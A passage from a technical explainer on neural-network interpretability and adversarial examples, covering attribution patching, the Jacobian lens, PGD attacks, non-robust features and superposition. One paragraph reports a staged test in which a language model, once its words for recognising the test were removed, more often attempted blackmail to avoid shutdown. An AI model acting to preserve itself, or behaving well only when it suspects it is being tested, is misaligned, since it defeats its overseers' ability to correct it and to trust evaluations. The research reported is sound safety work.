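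Kramár and colleagues tested these estimates on Pythia, a family of language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used each method to rank the components, checked them in that order with real patching, and counted the forward runs needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain AtP beat all the other approximations they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention components on the city prompt, most of the gain came from the softmax correction.

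For neurons, GradDrop recovered the largest effects that AtP had missed. Of the three neurons that stood out, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so a conflict between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why AtP missed it. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and, for many pairs, the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

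This experiment measured how well AtP finds the largest effects, and Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied the accuracy of the sizes in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In an example with the small language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also had the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to every unchecked estimate.

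On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same running time to check the largest estimates. Most of the error remained, so a single-prompt estimate is still better for choosing what to test than for reporting how much a component contributed. Estimates averaged over many prompts improved more. A component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next, and correcting for the error seen on earlier prompts reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task.

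Even exact patching can make a component that helped to produce the original answer appear unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate when it is patched.

### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching needs a second prompt to make its numbers interpretable. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use the model's own vocabulary instead. The title refers to a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but the researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

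A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens connects an earlier layer to this matrix in three steps.

1. For a position t in layer ℓ and a position t′ at or after t in the final layer, compute the Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t). It shows how a small change to the earlier vector shifts the later one.
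2. Average these matrices over the positions t and t′ and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is a single matrix, Jℓ, for each layer.
3. Multiply the activation hℓ from the prompt of interest by Jℓ, apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

As a formula:

lens(hℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jℓ · hℓ))

Each row of W_U · Jℓ is a direction in the activations of layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions lens vectors.

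Averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context. In a question about legs it also raises "eight" by 3, and in each other context it raises a different word by 3. Averaging over 1,000 contexts leaves "spider" at 1 and reduces "eight" to 0.003. The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", whereas a Jacobian from the legs question alone would have labelled it "eight".

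For the same reason, a readout does not explain a single output. It applies derivatives averaged over 1,000 other texts to the prompt's activation. We can do the same in the small network by treating its input as the earlier layer and averaging the Jacobians at P and Q. The row for logit B is (0, 2, 2) at P and (0, 0, 0) at Q, so the average is (0, 1, 1). Applying this average to Q gives class B a score of 0.7, although B's logit there is 0 and no small change to the input changes it. The averaged map correctly indicates that inputs like Q are related to B elsewhere, but it is wrong about what happened at Q. By contrast, Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces one output exactly but holds only for one input.

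The logit lens, which is older than the Jacobian lens, applies W_U directly to the earlier layer, as if Jℓ were the identity matrix. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but is less readable in earlier ones. The tuned lens, also older, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

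### Swapping and removing words

A readable list of words is weak evidence of what the model uses, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's activations and checked whether its answers changed. To swap two words, they calculated how much of each word's lens vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation containing 4 of the "spider" vector and 0.5 of the "ant" vector would then contain 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant".

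Completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate step "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

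The "spider" vector might contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The intermediate swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which supports the view that the model computes the animal before the number.

To test whether the lens vectors matter more than other directions, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without the lens and split each one into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They counted a success if the swapped-in item entered the model's top five answers. In the other experiment, they used 90 two-step questions and counted a success if the intended answer came first.

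| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| the lens part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| the remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of a representation in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second. The last row is the most informative because it indicates that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the lens part in later layers. However, the naming experiment scaled all the changes to the same size, so it compares directions at equal strength rather than the two parts as they naturally occur. The lens is also built from effects on output words, which partly explains its success at changing which word the model names. The two-step questions are the better test because the swapped word is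 not the answer.

Swaps also failed often. In another experiment, the researchers applied the same swap to different questions about one thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly visible through the lens.

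A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named language, and changed the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The readout alone could not have shown which of these tasks depended on the word.

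Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output. The strongest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text.

They also removed a set of words from Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The set included "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", which had appeared in the readouts. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The unaltered model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, although these figures alone cannot rule out that removing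 the words disrupted the model more generally. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

### Limits and outside checks

The lens has one vector for each vocabulary token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The readout is also an unordered list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

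In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next word. Some readouts from the layers in between also make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. They also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the lens vectors. An alarming word is therefore a reason to investigate, but a readout without one is not evidence that the model is doing nothing alarming.

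Others have rebuilt the method on open models. *JLence*, a reimplementation from the written description, covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the project's own tests, the Jacobians matched the effects of small actual changes to within about 1% to 2%. *jspace-lenses* provides lenses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models and pairs each standard lens with one that uses a backward pass modified by relevance propagation. Accurate Jacobians show that the calculation is correct, but the evidence for the claim that the words take part in the model's reasoning comes from the swaps and removals, which need repeating on these models too.

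*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the lens finds something significant inside models and that this helps to make them safer, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact. The warning applies most to the readouts. A prompt of a few hundred tokens, read at 25 layers, yields thousands of short word lists, and someone looking for signs of deceit will probably find a suggestive word in one of them. The swap experiments are less open to this kind of over-reading because the researchers chose the replacement word first and could predict which answer should follow.

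## Adversarial perturbations and what they show about the model

A map of the input gradient predicts how the output would respond to small changes in the image, and an adversarial perturbation makes one of those changes. Running the network on the altered image tests the prediction. It is harder to tell whether the change reveals anything about the original decision, because the change usually looks like faint static to a person.

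### The steepest change within a limit

Suppose someone wants to lower the margin as far as possible with a change δ of limited size. By the Taylor formula the margin changes by g·δ, so the best δ depends on how one measures size. If no input value may move by more than ε (a limit on the maximum norm), we can move each value by the full ε against the sign of its derivative:

δ = −ε · sign(g), which lowers the margin by ε · Σ|gi|

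If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that g·δ cannot fall below −|g|·|δ|. It reaches this value when δ points directly against g:

δ = −ε · g/|g|, which lowers the margin by ε · |g|

At P the margin is 1.5 and its gradient is (6, −5, −2). The absolute values sum to 13, so the sign step reaches the tie at ε = 1.5/13. The gradient's length is about 8.06, so the Euclidean step reaches the tie at 1.5/8.06.

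| Limit on | Step from P to the tie | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| each input value | (−0.115, 0.115, 0.115) | 0.115 | 0.200 |
| Euclidean length | (−0.138, 0.115, 0.046) | 0.138 | 0.186 |

The sign step changes x3 as much as x1, although the margin is three times as sensitive to x1, so a picture of such a perturbation doesn't show which pixels matter most.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the sign step as the fast gradient sign method. The method differentiates the loss for the correct label and moves the image to increase that loss. With two classes, this is the same step that lowers the margin, because the loss gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by a negative number, and taking the sign discards that number's size.

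A single step can miss inputs that become relevant along the way. At Q = (1, 0.5, 0.2) the derivative for x3 is zero, so the sign step leaves x3 alone. With ε = 0.4 it ends at (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), where the margin has fallen from 4.5 to 0.7 and the answer is still A. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = clip(x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)))

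The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and for photographs it also keeps pixel values in the valid range. With α = 0.2, the first two steps from Q also lead to (0.6, 0.9, 0.2). But h2 is now active, so the new gradient includes x3. Two more steps raise x3 to 0.6, while clipping holds x1 and x2 in place. The margin is then −0.1, and the answer is B.

The Euclidean version takes steps of fixed length along the gradient and shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. An attacker can steer the image towards a chosen class by lowering the loss for that class's label instead of raising the loss for the correct label.

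*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses adversarial training, the usual way to obtain a robust model. Each training step perturbs the images to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

### Many tiny changes in the same direction

In photographs, changes far smaller than 0.115 per value can be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs. In a linear model with weights w, the change δ = ε · sign(w) raises the output by

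ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one value stays at ε as n grows, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to n.

Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The output changes by 0.00012 with three inputs, but by 6 with the 150,528 values of a standard colour image, which is enough to overturn a confident prediction. Random changes of the same size to that image mostly cancel out and typically change the output by about 0.016. A network can therefore tolerate random noise but fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

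Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks use units such as ReLU, which keep them close to linear, because this makes them easy to train. In one test, a sign step with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them. When the researchers gradually increased the step for one digit, the logits changed along nearly straight segments and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. The misclassified images therefore fill broad regions that a random search is unlikely to find, although following the gradient leads directly to them.

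The argument could also explain transfer, the tendency of an image perturbed for one network to fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% when the deep network was paired with a deliberately nonlinear model.

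*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its perturbed version did not lie in the same linear piece of the network, and that the network was less linear in the sign direction than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The findings do refute the idea that one linear piece covers the whole step, but small contributions can still add up across many pieces if the derivatives mostly keep their signs.

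A larger gap is that the argument takes the weights as given. It shows how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training produced a network that responds to that change. Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest example was a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a sign step. In a linear model, this perturbation is just the sign of each weight, so it directly shows what the model uses. Yet the researchers remark that a person would not recognise it as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. The weights might reflect accidents of training, or the digits might contain information that people do not see.

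### Learning from seemingly wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence for the second possibility. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image. Useful features that lose this correlation are non-robust.

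For example, suppose that an obvious measurement averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1, while a faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The texture separates the classes better because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the two measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier gives the texture 40 times the weight of the obvious measurement. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the texture, even though a change of 0.2 turns A's typical texture into B's and barely affects the obvious measurement.

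To find out whether real perturbations exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on a collection of photographs.
2. For each training image, choose a new class and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the new class, whatever a person sees in it.
4. Train a second network on these images alone and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

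One collection was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The Euclidean length of the perturbation was at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per value if spread evenly. A perturbed dog still looked like a dog but might be labeled "frog". If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing that helps with real photographs.

The other collection, Restricted ImageNet, groups animal photographs from ImageNet into nine classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

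| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The accuracy in the last row is lower, but it is stronger evidence that the second network learned from the perturbations. If every dog image is labelled "frog", a dog's shape reliably predicts "frog" during training, so a network that learned from shape would call the dogs in the test set frogs. To classify those dogs correctly, the second network had to rely on what the perturbations had added to images of other animals labelled "dog".

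In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered randomly chosen images until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each one as it did to some other training image. They then gave each altered image the label of the training image it matched. The altered images should contain mainly features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 21.9% after perturbations of length 0.5. With the original training images, accuracy on perturbed images was 0% after ordinary training and 70.9% after adversarial training. Only part of the robustness carried over, but the layers and the training procedure had not changed, so a network's nearly linear design cannot be the whole cause of its vulnerability.

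If these results are right, an adversarial perturbation can identify evidence that the network uses and that also holds for new photographs, but that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people while a network relies on such features. They also object that SmoothGrad and similar methods make explanations more readable by imposing assumptions about how an explanation should look, and so hide features that the network uses.

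### The published replies

Several researchers responded in the online journal Distill. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that PGD might also add faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are chosen at random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them, but consistently shifting it by 0.1 towards the new class creates a correlation that a network can learn from. Goh estimated that this leakage could account for at least 23.5% out of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their experiment with fixed relabelling rules out leakage as the main explanation. A shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse a robust feature, so the feature still matches the original class rather than the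 new label.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the definition of a non-robust feature also covers the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. A perturbation could flip such a feature by changing only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that if the perturbations had worked this way, the network trained with fixed relabelling would have learned the robust part with the wrong label and failed on clean images.

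Another respondent, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from images that an imperfect model has mislabelled, and suggested that the labels pass the model's knowledge to the network. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on its labels learns to associate green with frogs too. They argued that the knowledge passed on must be useful on real photographs, because otherwise the network would do badly when tested on them.

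In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. New networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations use real features, and they saw the result as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights.

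Later papers questioned what kind of features these are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard, counting non-robust features as useful only if a model can also learn good general representations of images from them alone.

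A single perturbation could therefore reflect a real pattern in the data or a defect of one network. Testing it on independently trained networks gives some indication of which, since Nakkiran's bugs did not transfer. However, a perturbation based on a real pattern could also fail to transfer if the other networks do not use that feature.

### Superposition and interference

The features account says little about how a network stores its features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, locate a cause of vulnerability there. A layer with m units has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. For features with directions vi of length 1 and strengths ai, reading out feature j gives

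aj + Σ ai · (vi·vj)

where the sum runs over the other features. This sum is the interference. Natural images activate few features at once, so it usually stays small, but a perturbation can activate features in combinations that make it large.

Stevinson and colleagues studied the effect in an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The correct answer is therefore known after any perturbation. A matrix W compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the logit of class c is the dot product of the compressed vector with a class vector w_c. Their first proposition states that the Euclidean perturbation that most increases the margin of class k over class j is proportional to

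Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

A perturbation δ changes the compressed vector by Wδ and the margin by (w_k − w_j)·Wδ, which equals δ·Wᵀ(w_k − w_j). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, among perturbations of a given length, the change in margin is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how this causes errors. Classes 1, 2 and 3 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and the network uses each direction both to store a class's evidence and to read its logit. If the evidence is (0.8, 1, 0), class 2 is correct and leads class 1 by 0.2. The best perturbation towards class 1 is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41), and the two logits tie at (0.85, 0.95, 0.07). A slightly longer step makes the network answer class 1, although class 2 still has more evidence, because evidence for class 3 raises the logit of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. If the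 three directions were perpendicular, the best perturbation would be proportional to (1, −1, 0). The logits and the evidence would then both tie at (0.9, 0.9, 0), so the network's answer would change only when the correct answer did.

The arrangement of the class directions matters as well as the number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that if class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), evidence for it affects the logits of classes 1 and 2 equally, and the best perturbation for changing one of those two classes into the other leaves that evidence unchanged.

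The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity with the predicted direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction, Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), is the input gradient of the margin, which PGD is designed to follow. A search method that uses no gradients is a more informative test, and it still reached 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

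Changing the amount of superposition provides better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial perturbation. With two dimensions, accuracy on perturbed inputs fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

Superposition can also explain transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products are the same, and so are the best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. With correlations among all the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way every time, and 98% transferred.

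### Evidence from image networks

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final logits. For each successful perturbation, they used input gradients to estimate how much it changed each class's logit. They also predicted these changes from the class vectors alone, by taking the dot product of each vector with w_t − w_s, where s is the original class and t the new one. One perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted.

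With the original and new classes left out, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. A high correlation in two dimensions is partly unavoidable, because with ten class vectors in so few dimensions, a move towards one class necessarily shifts most of the others. But the effect does not require a deliberately narrow layer. Without that layer, stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the activations occupied from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

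The accuracy figures fit the theory less well. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions, enough for ten perpendicular class vectors, raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but on perturbed images only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that narrow layers do not cause vulnerability merely by reducing the network's capacity. The small gain on perturbed images also suggests that overlap between the class vectors is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable, since providing enough dimensions removed the problem in the artificial task. Earlier layers may contain the overlap that matters, but the team has only preliminary results for them. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

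Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider it possible that superposition is the primary cause of vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. In a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them, increasing superposition increased vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

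Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The approximations were better for robust versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In the last stage, images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images, while a single sign step raised the number by only 2%. Both findings fit the interference account, but other explanations are possible. Robust networks may also discard fine detail, which could make their activations easier to approximate, and the autoencoders might represent perturbed images poorly because they learned from ordinary ones.

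*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In the same kind of small network, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces the overlap because the network drops fragile features and has fewer to store.

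The link is plausible, but the design makes the result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the perturbations was a tenth of the average length of an input. At the highest sparsity, the perturbations had a size of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so a perturbation could overwhelm any weak feature. Ilyas and colleagues also use "non-robust" for features that predict a label, but this network reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so the term does not have that meaning here.

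### Where the accounts disagree

| | Linearity | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the perturbation changes | many inputs slightly, in line with the weights | faint patterns that help to predict the new class in real images | overlapping features, some unrelated to either class |
| Why it transfers | networks learn similar weights | networks learn the same fragile features | networks arrange their features alike |
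| What should reduce vulnerability | less linear networks | data or training that exclude fragile features | more dimensions or less harmful overlap |

These causes can act together: overlap between features can determine which direction is sensitive, and the large number of pixels can mean that a tiny step in that direction is enough. The features and superposition accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the pattern in the data and on which changes the adversary may make. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. If the first view is right, extra dimensions will not help as long as the fragile patterns remain useful, which fits the small gain from widening the vision transformer's last layer. If the second is right, two networks can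 learn the same features and still not share perturbations, as in the artificial task with independent inputs.

The relabelling experiment does not settle the matter. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a second network can learn from perturbed images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the three-class example, the perturbation towards class 1 raises the evidence for class 1 and lowers it for class 2. That is correct information about class 1, but the perturbation also raises the irrelevant evidence for class 3. A network trained on such perturbations could learn something true along with something false. This mixture might explain some of the gap between 43.7% and 95.3% on CIFAR-10, but the misleading visible features might also contribute.

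This disagreement affects how to interpret a perturbation. If the perturbation exploits non-robust features, the pattern it adds is evidence for the new class, even if no person can see why. Some of the pattern may concern neither class if the perturbation exploits interference instead, as with the horse and the ship in the truck example. A decisive test would change how much the features in an image network overlap while keeping the features themselves the same. Gorton and Lewis report that they have no way to control superposition in real networks, so the evidence that it causes vulnerability has so far come mainly from artificial tasks.

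## Why some gradients look like objects and others like noise

Following the input gradient of an ordinary image classifier mostly adds static to the picture, but with a robust model the same steps add recognisable parts of objects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) traces this observation to Tsipras and colleagues, who found that robust models had gradients much closer to human perception. Santurkar and colleagues then produced rudimentary images with a single robust classifier by repeatedly following the gradient of a class score. Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" and also found them in randomly smoothed models, which average their output over noisy copies of the input. The reverse also seems to hold, since Ganz and colleagues made networks more robust by training them to have such gradients.

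Engineers already use this effect. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, steers an image generator with the gradients of a robust classifier. But the robust training objective has no term for human perception, so the visible structure in these gradients needs an explanation.

### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

At any image, a small change splits into a part in the tangent space, which stays close to the data manifold, and a perpendicular part that leads off it. Srinivas and colleagues use this split to define two quantities for an output f. The first measures how much of the output's response to random noise u comes from u_off, the perpendicular part of the noise:

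ρ1 = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

A network with a small ρ1 is off-manifold robust. The second quantity measures how much of the gradient g lies outside the tangent space, where g_on is the part inside it:

ρ2 = |g − g_on|² / |g|²

Their first theorem states that ρ1 and ρ2 are equal when the noise is Gaussian and very weak. By the Taylor formula, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u for weak noise u. If every entry of u has variance σ², the average of (g·u)² is σ²|g|². Removing the tangent part of u changes g·u in the same way as removing the tangent part of g, so the average of (g·u_off)² is σ²|g − g_on|². Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves ρ2.

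In the small network, suppose again that natural inputs satisfy x2 = x1/2. At P the gradient of the margin, (6, −5, −2), projects onto this manifold as (2.8, 1.4, −2). The squared length falls from 65 to 13.8, so only 21% of it lies along the manifold and ρ2 is 0.79. For a random direction, the average would be two thirds. The sign for x2 flips because raising x2 alone lowers A's margin, but on the manifold x2 rises only together with x1, which raises the margin by more.

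Now change the hidden units to

h1 = max(0, 1.2·x1 + 0.6·x2)

h2 = max(0, 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2 + x3 − 1)

and keep the output weights. Whenever x2 = x1/2, both units have the same values as before, so the two networks agree on every natural input. But the new network's gradient at P is (2.8, 1.4, −2), the projection of the old one, and the shortest perturbation to a tie is 0.40 long instead of 0.19. Accuracy on natural inputs cannot distinguish these networks, while their saliency maps and their adversarial perturbations differ.

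The example also suggests why robust training would favour the second network. One form of robust training adds a penalty λ|g|² to the loss, where |g|² is the sum of the squared lengths of the tangent and perpendicular parts. Shrinking the tangent part eventually raises the network's error, because it makes the network less responsive to differences between natural images, but shrinking the perpendicular part does not. In this example, the penalty falls from 65 to 13.8 while the outputs on natural images stay the same.

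Srinivas and colleagues make this argument in general terms and acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training works this way in deep networks. The argument is exact for a linear model, because a penalty on the weights keeps them within the span of the training data. Superposition may also contribute, since adversarial training appears to reduce it.

### What the best possible classifier would highlight

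A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still highlight the wrong things, such as the grass behind a dog. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution of the images in each class and computes the class probabilities from it. Its gradient is

gradient of log p(i|x) = gradient of log p(x|i) − Σ p(k|x) · gradient of log p(x|k)

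where p(x|k) is the density of images of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Each density gradient is tangent to the data manifold, so their weighted sum is too. (The densities are undefined off the manifold, so the proof assumes a data distribution that a little noise has spread into the surrounding space.)

They then divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background the distractor. The distractor contributes the same amount to every class's density gradient, and the subtraction removes it. Suppose an image has one animal pixel and one background pixel, the density gradients for cat and dog are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. For "cat" the formula gives

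(3, 1) − 0.8·(3, 1) − 0.2·(−1, 1) = (0.8, 0)

The narrower signal manifold excludes the background pixel. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose that gradients look aligned to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

Some data sets have no distractor. If a data set has many varied classes, the background can also help to identify the class, so even a perfect classifier's gradient will spread over the whole image. A handwritten digit on a black background has no distractor either, because the entire digit helps to identify it.

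### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then added noise of a fixed size along or perpendicular to this space and measured how much the output changed.

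| Strength of robust training | Response to noise off the manifold | Response to noise on the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | the larger of the two | moderate | high | noisy |
| intermediate ("Bayes-aligned") | the smaller of the two | about the same as before | still high | resembles the object |
| excessive | small | falling | drops steeply | alignment declines |

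The different kinds of training produced the same pattern, which favours the manifold explanation over one specific to adversarial perturbations. The drop in accuracy also fits the trade-off argument, because it began when the networks became less sensitive to natural differences.

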